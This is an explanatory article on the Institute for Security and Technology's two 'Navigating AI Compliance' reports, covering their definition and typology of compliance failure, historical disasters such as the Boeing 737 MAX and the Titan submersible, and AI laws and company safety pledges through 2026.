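# Navigating AI Compliance: The Institute for Security and Technology's Reports on How Safety Rules Fail

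## The two reports and what they mean by compliance failure

*Navigating AI Compliance* is a pair of reports about how organisations that build or use artificial intelligence come to break the rules that apply to them, and how they could avoid it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit US think tank, published them in December 2024 and March 2025. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who leads IST's working group on AI risk, and Tiffany Saade wrote both. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (2024), they examine eleven disasters and scandals outside AI, including the Three Mile Island accident and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, and sort the causes into three kinds of failure. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (2025), they propose 39 measures to prevent similar failures.

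The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data science, paid for the series. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025), the foundation had by then supported two years of the institute's research on AI models, and the second report drew on 20 working group members from AI labs, the wider tech industry, policymaking and research. Some of the advice to AI companies therefore comes from people in the industry.

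The two authors read laws, guidance and standards on AI, wrote up the historical cases, and searched databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and fines. They also interviewed more than 20 people, from machine learning engineers to compliance officers and lawyers, and IST held two closed-door meetings to gather further views. The authors do not explain in Part 1 how they sampled the databases or weighed the interviews, so readers cannot check how they got from the evidence to the categories. They also chose the cases informally. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), an interview about the first report, Tkeshelashvili explained that the older cases are well documented and familiar to a broad audience, and that the newer ones help to draw parallels with current problems in technology.

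### Where the idea came from

The concept of compliance failure began in an earlier IST report, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, in which Brammer (2023) examined how the danger from a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) changes as its developer gives outsiders more access. Brammer listed six risks: a race to the bottom among AI labs, malicious use, capabilities that developers did not foresee, compliance failure, the removal of humans from decisions, and the reinforcement of bias. Brammer then used a matrix to rate each risk at seven levels of access, from models that never leave the company to models whose every component anyone can download.

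The risk of compliance failure is rated low for a fully closed model, for one that outsiders know only from a technical paper, and for one that they use through an API, a connection that lets them send queries while the model stays on the developer's servers. It rises to medium when people can download the model after registering, to medium-high when they can download it without registering, and to high when the model is fully open. Brammer uses "compliance mechanisms" to mean the technical, legal and policy tools that enforce a model's terms of use. The risk is higher for downloadable models because the developer can apply those terms "top-down" and cut a user off while the model is on its own servers, but not after the user has downloaded it. Nihill's press article, *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*, reported the warning that users can change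 fully open models "beyond the jurisdiction of any enforcement authority".

All this assumes that users break the rules and developers enforce them. Brammer names developer organisations as one source of the risk, alongside users and the models themselves, but the ratings don't account for it. A closed lab that ignores its own safety rules is still rated low-risk. The matrix treats bias differently, rating fully closed models medium-high because outsiders cannot see the flaws and so cannot get them corrected. If the same reasoning were applied to a lab's conduct, the closed end of the scale would no longer look safe. The compliance ratings are based on rounds of working group discussion, and Brammer cites no incidents to support them.

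A year later, Tkeshelashvili and Saade shifted the focus to the developer. They present their work as a closer look at one of the six risks, and they credit the 2023 report with defining it as an "inability or unwillingness" to follow safety procedures, verification mechanisms and legal requirements. But their historical cases are about companies and agencies, hardly ever about customers, and they warn AI companies against overstating what a system can do or releasing it undertested. Openness comes up only in a short aside on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. They also count cutting corners to reach the market first as a possible compliance failure in AI. Brammer had classed that behaviour under the race to the bottom, so the category is now broader than it was in the 2023 report.

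### The definition and the five sources of rules

Tkeshelashvili and Saade define compliance failure in AI as "the failure to align with" existing laws, government guidance, "globally accepted norms", standards, voluntary commitments, and organisational policies, "whether publicly announced or confidential". The definition covers only rules that "focus on responsible AI governance". In Part 2 they make clear that failing to follow any one of these counts as a compliance failure.

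The closing phrase is best read as covering any rule that bears on how a company builds or uses AI. A strict reading would exclude every law that isn't specifically about AI, and with it some of the reports' examples. One is iTutor, an online tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software programmed to reject older job applicants. That lawsuit was brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which dates from 1967.

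The six items come from five sources of rules, with voluntary commitments placed under organisational policies.

| Source | Meaning in Part 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Binding rules at any level, including older laws that never mention AI | The GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Guidance | Non-binding recommendations, usually from governments | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST |
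| Norms | Evolving principles, usually from international bodies and summits | The AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |
| Standards | Specifications from dedicated standards organisations | IEEE 7000, an engineering standard on ethical concerns in system design |
| Organisational policies | A company's internal rules and its public pledges | The AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

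Only the first of these rows is binding. A company that disregards the NIST framework has a compliance failure by this definition, even though nobody can fine it for that. In practice, complainants also use non-binding sources to seek enforcement of binding ones. Tkeshelashvili and Saade note that when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019 to investigate the hiring software firm HireVue, it cited the OECD principles in its complaint. The non-binding sources are also multiplying quickly, and governments can withdraw them overnight. Tkeshelashvili and Saade count 14 AI-related standards in 2020 and 117 by June 2024. Several of their examples of guidance stem from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, a month after Part 1 came out.

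Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that the aim was to describe types of rule, with examples, rather than catalogue every framework, so that companies could classify new frameworks as they appeared. That approach is still useful, though the examples are more dated.

### Three actors and four breakdowns

Tkeshelashvili and Saade divide the field into regulators, builders and users. A regulator is anyone who creates compliance mechanisms, including professional boards as well as governments. Builders develop the models. Users are everyone else who deploys or uses the technology, so a bank that puts a chatbot on its website is a user, as is the person typing into it. These roles can overlap, as they normally do for the fifth source of rules. An AI lab that writes its own safety policy is both a builder and a regulator, because the policy is a compliance mechanism.

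Compliance failure, on their account, arises when the relationship among the three breaks down, and they describe four ways this can happen:

- Regulators write rules that are too strict or impractical, and builders ignore them or find workarounds.
- Builders keep to the rules, but users get round the safeguards.
- Users behave as they should, but builders have put the safeguards in place so poorly that they do not work.
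- Builders and users both follow the rules, but regulators misunderstand the technology or how people use it, and so fail to prevent harm.

The 2023 picture was of users getting around safeguards. The shoddy safeguard is new, and it puts the fault with the developer. None of the four situations involves a builder knowingly breaking a reasonable rule for profit. The builders in them defy only bad rules, and they fail to meet good ones only through weak execution. Yet knowingly breaking a reasonable rule for profit is close to what happened at FTX and the blood-testing company Theranos, two of the cases the analysis relies on most. The four situations are offered as examples, so a reader can add a fifth, and anyone using the scheme to think about AI companies under commercial pressure probably should.

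### Three hard cases

Suppose a company's safety policy says that it will not release a model above a certain level of capability until a particular protection is in place. A new model approaches that level before the protection is ready, so the company raises the level, publishes the new policy and releases the model. Under the definition, the company has never failed to align with its policy, because only the current rules count. The change could still count as a failure if the old policy was a voluntary commitment to the public, which the company then broke. Tkeshelashvili and Saade list voluntary commitments separately, so they could make this argument, but they do not say when a policy amounts to a commitment or whether the company may withdraw one. Companies need some freedom to revise their policies, since a policy written before anyone understood a risk may be wrong, but the definition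 does not distinguish a sound revision from an evasion.

The second case is a company that breaks a confidential policy. This counts as a compliance failure under the definition, but outsiders can record it only if an employee comes forward or a court orders documents released. That affects the evidence in Navigating AI Compliance. Its four recent AI examples (iTutor, HireVue, the facial recognition firm Clearview AI and the software company Workday) all left a public record of lawsuits, complaints or regulators' fines, and all concern privacy or discrimination, where outsiders have legal rights to assert. A lab that skips an internal safety test leaves no such record. The definition also creates an awkward incentive, because strict internal rules give a company more ways to fail, and a company can avoid this kind of failure entirely by having no rules. Counting breaches of policy measures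 how far a company falls short of its own promises rather than how safe it is.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade's four breakdowns include harm that occurs when regulators misunderstand the technology, even though everyone followed every rule. Their definition of compliance failure excludes this case, since nobody has failed to align with anything. One could argue that the regulator neglected a duty of its own, which works where such a duty exists. For example, the US aviation regulator had a legal duty when it left much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. The argument doesn't work where the rule-makers did their job competently and the technology surprised them.

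Part 2 takes the opposite position without mentioning the change. Its summary states that unintended consequences "are not to be confused with compliance failure". A later passage softens this, saying that an unintended consequence should "not always" be attributed to a compliance failure, because nobody yet understands all the ways AI can fail. The firmer version is better. If every harm counts as a compliance failure, the term means only "something went wrong" and hides a practical difference in remedies. Training, oversight or punishment is the remedy when people break a good rule, but a bad rule that people follow needs to be replaced.

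### The rules in late 2026

What a definition tied to existing rules covers changes as legislatures pass new laws. Tkeshelashvili and Saade list four state laws, all signed in 2024, that apply to private companies building or using AI.

| Law | Main duty | Start date in Part 1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149 | Tell consumers, in certain circumstances, that they are dealing with AI | 1 May 2024 | Took effect; amendments in 2025 narrowed the duty and set an expiry date of July 2027 |
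| California AB 2013 | Disclose information about the data used to train generative AI | 1 January 2026 | Took effect on that date |
| California SB 942 | Offer free AI detection tools, for systems with over a million monthly users | 1 January 2026 | The legislature moved the start to 2 August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 205 | Take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems | 1 February 2026 | The legislature repealed it before it took effect |

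AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, also gives the August date for SB 942, but its entries need checking. In July 2026, it still listed Colorado's SB 205 as enacted, two months after the repeal.

The Colorado law had the heaviest penalty of the four, $20,000 per violation, but it was repealed before it bound anyone. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal to 14 May 2026, when it was replaced by SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower but still significant for the automated decision systems it covers. Enforcement may also be lenient at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a grace period or a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules, on behalf of the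 US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The state had offered only a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw objects does not bind the attorney general. With that focus, a careless breach in early 2027 could legally be a compliance failure and still go unpunished.

None of the four laws deals with catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, but newer laws do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU,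 makers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and keep a copyright policy since August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine model makers began in August 2026.

SB 53 bears directly on the first two hard cases. It lets the state enforce a large developer's published safety policy. A developer can still legally rewrite the policy to evade a commitment, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can also redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but it must keep the full text for five years. If it breaches a redacted clause, there is therefore a record of what it committed to, and an employee could come forward, since the law protects those who report serious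 dangers.

The definition assumes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, which is still true in December 2026. Congress has passed narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, but none of the wider bills has become law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of them across both chambers in September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that progress might be slow. The draft that would change the most is in the Senate, where negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If it passed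 in that form, companies would have a single federal standard to refer to, and several of the state laws described here, possibly including SB 53, could stop applying.

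## Three kinds of failure, drawn from eleven cases

Tkeshelashvili and Saade sort compliance failures by where in an organisation the fault lies. In an institutional failure, leaders do not build a culture of compliance, set the necessary policies or create the structure to carry them out, such as an audit committee or a compliance officer. In a procedural failure, the organisation has policies, but its procedures and staff training do not match them. In a performance failure, an employee does not follow an established process, or an automated system does not work as intended.

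A bank that should check borrowers' incomes before lending can fail to do so in three ways. If the directors never adopt such a rule, or adopt one but make nobody responsible for enforcing it, the failure is institutional. If the rule exists but the loan form has no space for income and new staff never learn about the rule, the failure is procedural. If the form and training are fine but a clerk leaves the box blank, or the software approves the loan anyway, it is a performance failure. The categories can overlap, as Tkeshelashvili and Saade acknowledge, and a bad decision by an organization's leaders often causes problems at lower levels.

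### The eleven cases

| Case | What went wrong | Cost | Main-text example of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Staff errors, design flaws and faulty equipment at a US nuclear plant | Partial meltdown; about $973 million in clean-up | Procedural and performance failure |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Flawed Soviet reactor, broken safety procedures, poor safety culture | Mass contamination; up to 4,000 projected deaths | Procedural failure |
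| Challenger, 1986 | Rocket seals failed in the cold after engineers had warned against launching | Seven deaths | None given |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Debts at times over 30 times the bank's capital, and accounting that hid them | Largest bankruptcy in US history | Institutional failure |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | A political consultancy took Facebook users' data without consent | $5 billion penalty for Facebook | None given |
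| Theranos, 2018 | False claims about a blood-testing device | Company dissolved; founder convicted | Institutional failure |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Flight software forced two planes into dives | 346 deaths; fleet grounded for about 20 months | None given |
| FTX, 2022 | The founder diverted customers' deposits | Billions lost; 25-year sentence for the founder | Institutional failure |
| Titan, 2023 | An uncertified submersible imploded | Five deaths | None given |
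| 23andMe, 2023 | A hacker got into customers' genetic profiles | Data on about 7 million people exposed | None given |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty security update crashed Windows computers | 8.5 million computers down; over 7,000 flights cancelled | Performance failure |

The main text names only six of the cases as examples. An appendix colour-codes all eleven by category but doesn't explain the classifications. It marks those of Titan, 23andMe and CrowdStrike as "possibly" because inquiries were still open in December 2024. The main text, however, presents CrowdStrike as an example of performance failure without that qualification.

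The appendix dates the Titan disaster to 2022, but it happened in 2023. It is also imprecise about Chernobyl, attributing thousands of casualties to the explosion and radiation illness. The explosion itself killed two workers. The UN press release cited there put confirmed radiation deaths below 50 by mid-2005, and the figure in the thousands is a projection of later deaths.

### The 737 MAX in all three categories

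Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the same fault killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

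The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most useful account for testing the categories. Democratic staff wrote it without the committee's Republicans, but they could draw on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and much of what follows comes from Boeing's own emails and test documents.

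Boeing's institutional failure began with financial pressure. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the company had to cut each plane's price by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more planes, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Boeing made avoiding it a design objective. To lower costs, the company also cut 2,000 working hours from avionics testing in 2012, and senior officials kept a countdown clock in their conference room. When a plant supervisor told the 737's general manager in 2018 that the armed forces would stop production over safety problems like those at the factory, the manager replied, by the supervisor's account, that "the military is not a profit-making organization."

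Boeing's procedures did not match its policies either. Its design requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with a pilot's recovery from a dive. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that made the software more powerful at low speeds, and nobody repeated the failure analysis. One of them, the chief project engineer, did not know that MCAS depended on a single sensor. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

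The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a reaction within four seconds. At least four of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but committee staff found no evidence that any of the four told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

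The last failures in the chain were performance failures. The sensors gave false readings, and an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but planned to leave the fix until 2020. The captain who flew the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed encountered the same fault and landed safely, but did not record in the maintenance log how the crew had dealt with it.

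The 737 MAX therefore fits all three categories, but several parts of the case could go in more than one. Removing MCAS from the manual left a gap in training, which is procedural, but it was done to meet a commercial goal set by managers, which is institutional. MCAS itself is harder to place. It performed "as intended" when it responded to a false reading the way its designers had specified, but the design was flawed. The appendix lists design flaws among the causes of five of the eleven disasters, yet none of the categories clearly covers a bad design that everyone carried out correctly.

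It is also unclear how much of this was a compliance failure. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the rules, and House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff replied that two crashes of a compliant plane showed the rules were "fundamentally flawed". Boeing's defence weakened in January 2021, when it admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The broken alert was also a breach, because it was part of the approved design. But no rule required Boeing to hand over the ten-second test result, so better compliance alone would not have revealed it.

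### Where the boundaries give way

Tkeshelashvili and Saade give Chernobyl as an example of procedural failure, but their appendix quotes the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's finding that the accident arose from a "deficient safety culture", in which people had known about dangerous features of the reactor and not corrected them. That is an institutional failure by Tkeshelashvili and Saade's own definition. The procedural label better fits the group's 1986 account, which mainly blamed the operators for violating procedures. In the revised report quoted in the appendix, the group gave more weight to the design and the culture, and withdrew some of the alleged violations because the rules then in force had allowed those actions.

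Chernobyl could belong in both categories, since they may overlap, but overlap makes the labels less informative. Investigators who look long enough will find a poor decision by leaders, a gap in procedure and somebody's mistake in almost any large disaster. A company needs to know which of these mattered most, and the typology has no test for that.

Fraud is a bigger problem for the scheme, because the definition of institutional failure doesn't separate it from ignorance. Theranos gave investors falsified lab reports. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, moved customers' money through more than 100 entities and backdated documents to cover it up. Both cases fit the definition because neither company's leaders were committed to compliance, but an honest start-up whose founders didn't know what an audit committee was would fit it too. Brammer's 2023 phrase, "inability or unwillingness", at least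 distinguished the two. The difference affects the remedy, since founders who don't know how to run a compliance programme can hire someone who does, but a fraudster can lie to that person, so auditors, regulators or prosecutors have to intervene from outside. Lehman is somewhere in between, because it had risk limits but its managers repeatedly overrode them.

The labels are also inconsistent on deception. Tkeshelashvili and Saade say that obscuring an AI system's limitations could be a procedural failure, but they class the Theranos case, in which the company obscured the limitations of a blood test, as an institutional failure.

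Challenger is difficult in another way, because accounts of its cause differ. The presidential commission that investigated it, which Tkeshelashvili and Saade quote, found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent history of problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and that NASA had become less thorough under schedule pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first found hot-gas damage to a seal in 1981, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and reported it through the formal review. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they followed the same steps and accepted it too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance: each decision was reasonable by the standard of the one before, so engineers gradually came to accept more damage.

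In Vaughan's account, people at NASA largely followed the rules, even on the night before the launch, when engineers who feared the cold could not produce the kind of data the review process required. Leaders had set policies, procedures matched those policies and staff followed the procedures, so NASA could have passed a checklist based on the three categories in 1985. One could still call the result an institutional failure, but only by stretching the term to include leaders who did most of what the definition requires.

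### What later inquiries found

The cases that were open in December 2024 have since progressed, Titan's the furthest. In August 2025, the US Coast Guard blamed the submersible's owner, OceanGate, for inadequate design and safety procedures and described a "toxic workplace culture" (Bahgat, 2025, *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*). Two months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that OceanGate had not tested the vessel adequately and did not know that it was damaged (Fatimah, 2025, *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*). The board also found that voluntary guidance and US passenger vessel regulations were not suited well enough to such craft to ensure safety, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

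The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026) gives the most detailed findings available on OceanGate's decisions. The hull of its submersible, Titan, was a carbon-fibre cylinder, an untried choice for carrying people to the depth of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres. OceanGate built two one-third scale models, which failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres. It then changed the manufacturing method and built a full-size hull without building new models first. It tested that hull under deep-sea pressure four times, while normal engineering practice would be hundreds or possibly thousands of cycles. Nobody knew how many dives the hull would survive. Titan imploded on its 88th dive, according to ABC News' *Titan submersible disaster caused by design flaws, company failures* (2026), but the hull that failed had made fewer, because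 OceanGate had replaced the original cylinder after finding damage in 2019.

The OceanGate case involved all three kinds of failure. A system that listened for breaking fibres was supposed to warn the crew in time to surface and leave the vessel, which could take three and a half hours, but it did not work as intended on the last dive. Sensors had recorded abnormal strain in July 2022, four days after people on board heard a loud bang, but OceanGate had no set procedure for handling anomalies and kept the hull in service. Both failures stemmed from the way the company made decisions. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that engineers and marine experts met resistance when they raised concerns, that some left because of it, and that the chief executive's own view of risk prevailed. He died on the dive, so he seems to have believed the vessel was safe, unlike FTX's founder, who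 knew that the company's reassurances were false.

A hacker got into 23andMe accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, dates the attack to April to September 2023 and counts 155,592 affected UK residents. The ICO investigated jointly with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025) puts the total at almost 7 million customers. Customers who reused passwords had made the attack easier, but the regulators held the company responsible. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted their findings that 23andMe lacked effective systems to detect or respond to threats and "failed to properly investigate signals" of an attack. The lack of effective systems points to an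 institutional or procedural failure, and the neglected signals also point to a performance failure.

The main technical account of the CrowdStrike crash is the company's own analysis from August 2024. The update expected 21 pieces of input, but the software on customers' computers supplied 20, so the program read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests had not covered the missing input, and the company sent the update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. The crash was a performance failure, but the lack of a staged release was a choice about procedure. Tkeshelashvili and Saade note that earlier successful updates had given CrowdStrike confidence in its checks, which sounds much like Vaughan's account of NASA.

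Chernobyl, Titan and CrowdStrike suggest that a case's category depends partly on how far the investigation has gone. The first reports describe the part that broke or the person who erred, while investigators with years to work and access to internal records trace the failure to managers. If so, the classification of the CrowdStrike outage as a performance failure in late 2024 may reflect the evidence available then more than the cause.

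### What eleven failures can prove

Tkeshelashvili and Saade chose eleven cases that all ended badly, partly because readers would know them. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome. If 90% of organisations that suffered disasters had been under pressure to hurry, and so had 90% of comparable organisations that avoided disaster, learning that a company is in a hurry would not change the odds of disaster. If only 30% of the safe organisations had been under that pressure, learning this would triple the odds. The eleven cases can give a rough figure for the organisations that failed, but none for those that avoided disaster. Airbus, for example, was in the same race as Boeing, but a study of failures leaves it out.

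Tkeshelashvili and Saade write that historical and current patterns of failure let them build a "predictive model", though they say they are cautious about explicit predictions. They are right to be cautious, because eleven famous failures cannot show which practices separate safe organisations from unsafe ones, or how common each kind of failure is.

The cases can still suggest causes to look for, and a well-documented case can show how a cause worked. Boeing's records document how the Southwest contract led to the missing pages in the pilots' manual, which would be worth knowing even if no other company had done the same. A single case can also disprove an assumption, such as that a certified aircraft must be safe.

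A case that includes a success is even more useful. On 28 October 2018 the Lion Air plane had the same bad sensor and the same MCAS activations as on the next day, when it crashed. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely in Jakarta. Because so much else was the same on both flights, the comparison points to two specific remedies, telling pilots about MCAS and making sure that crews record what they did to survive a fault.

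### Accidents that rules may not prevent

Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite two classic books on accidents in passing. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce disasters however well people manage them, because their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and their processes are so tightly linked that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

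If Perrow is right, sorting such an accident into procedural and performance failures misses its cause, because each fault was minor and the damage came from their combination. Extra safeguards could even make things worse by adding more parts that interact. But the theory covers fewer cases than its fame suggests. Perrow did not count Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents, and FTX clearly wasn't one. Even Three Mile Island is disputed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that the same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, where operators made the same mistake but avoided serious damage because the plant was running at low power. Warning of that incident never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. Passing on warnings is an ordinary management task, so the typology is the better guide for most of the eleven cases.

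Research on high-reliability organisations looks at successes instead of failures. From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied places that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. One recurring feature is deference to expertise, which means that the decision about a problem goes to whoever understands it best, whatever their rank. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada used this as a standard for judging OceanGate. Deference to expertise is not quite the same as a culture of compliance, since an organisation can follow every procedure and still ignore its engineers. The Berkeley research has the reverse of Tkeshelashvili and Saade's problem, because failed organisations may have had many of the same habits as the successful ones it studied.

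The political scientist Scott Sagan got around both problems in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near-misses in the US nuclear arsenal, which had never caused an accidental war and so looked like a success. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found enough such incidents to conclude that Perrow's pessimism fitted the record better than the high-reliability view. The military had also learned less from these incidents than it could have, because units had reasons to play down their mistakes and secrecy kept others from hearing about them.

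## Do the lessons carry over to AI companies?

Tkeshelashvili and Saade take four lessons for AI from the historical cases:

- Companies should not put speed and market position before safety, as Theranos and Boeing did. An AI company should avoid overstating what its systems can do or releasing them undertested, above all in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Independent experts should verify AI systems and what companies claim about them. Almost all the cases involved poor transparency and oversight, and many AI models are hard to inspect.
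- Companies should control how they collect and use personal data, which Facebook failed to do in the Cambridge Analytica affair.
- Regulation should adapt as the technology changes, and regulators should understand what they regulate. Lehman Brothers and Boeing both had regulators who missed serious problems.

The step from those cases to AI is an argument by analogy, and it needs three premises:

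1. Past failures had organisational causes that recur from one industry to another.
2. AI companies face the same pressures.
3. Safeguards that would have helped the earlier organisations would also work for AI companies.

The eleven disasters make it plausible that such causes recur but cannot prove it, because the cases were chosen for having ended badly. The other two premises are about AI, and much more evidence on them is available now than in December 2024.

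### Four disputes over privacy and hiring

The AI evidence in Part 1 comes mainly from four companies' legal troubles. Clearview AI built a facial recognition tool from more than three billion faceprints, and by September 2024 its fines from European regulators totalled about $110 million. Regulators have had more difficulty getting the company to comply. In 2023 the French regulator fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it was complying with an earlier order. In the UK, Clearview won an appeal that year on the ground that British data protection law did not apply to it, but a higher tribunal ruled against it on that point in October 2025. In the United States, a judge approved a class settlement in March 2025 that gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company, which could not afford a large cash payment.

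HireVue, whose software assesses job candidates on video, stopped analysing their faces in 2021 after the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Applicants still sued it the next year under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and in 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed another complaint, alleging that HireVue's software had disadvantaged a deaf Indigenous woman who sought a promotion at the software company Intuit.

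iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the federal age discrimination case. Its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 applicants in all. One of them found out by applying again with a later date of birth, which got her an interview. Tkeshelashvili and Saade file the case under algorithmic bias, but a fixed age limit needs no AI, and a clerk with a list of birth dates could have applied the same rule.

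*Mobley v. Workday* is a better test because it concerns screening tools that recommend or reject candidates for many employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Derek Mobley's claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

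These disputes support the lesson about personal data and show that older laws can apply to AI. They offer much less support for the parallel with Chernobyl or the 737 MAX, because none of the four companies develops the most advanced models and none of the harms was physical or sudden. Tkeshelashvili and Saade warn that breaches in high-risk settings could be worse, but their example, a medical AI that exposes patients' records, is also about privacy. Any evidence that developers of the most advanced models could fail as Boeing did has to come from studying those companies.

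### Pressure from rivals

Boeing's rush to match Airbus has a close counterpart in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a campaigning think tank, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and it may believe that less careful rivals will take the lead. That reasoning makes sense for each company, but if they all follow it, none of them will pause.

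An AI company may still slow down despite its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a model evaluation, and to early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August.

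So one company did pause a few months after its written pledge to pause had become weaker, even though pausing hurt it somewhat and a close rival carried on. A joint pause would hurt each company less. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea at a staff meeting in September, but agreement with competitors might be difficult. The premise that AI companies face the kind of pressure Boeing faced therefore looks sound, but we can't predict from it how any one company will respond.

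### Whether developers keep their commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most direct study of compliance with voluntary pledges, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. Still, outsiders usually can't find out whether these companies kept their promises.

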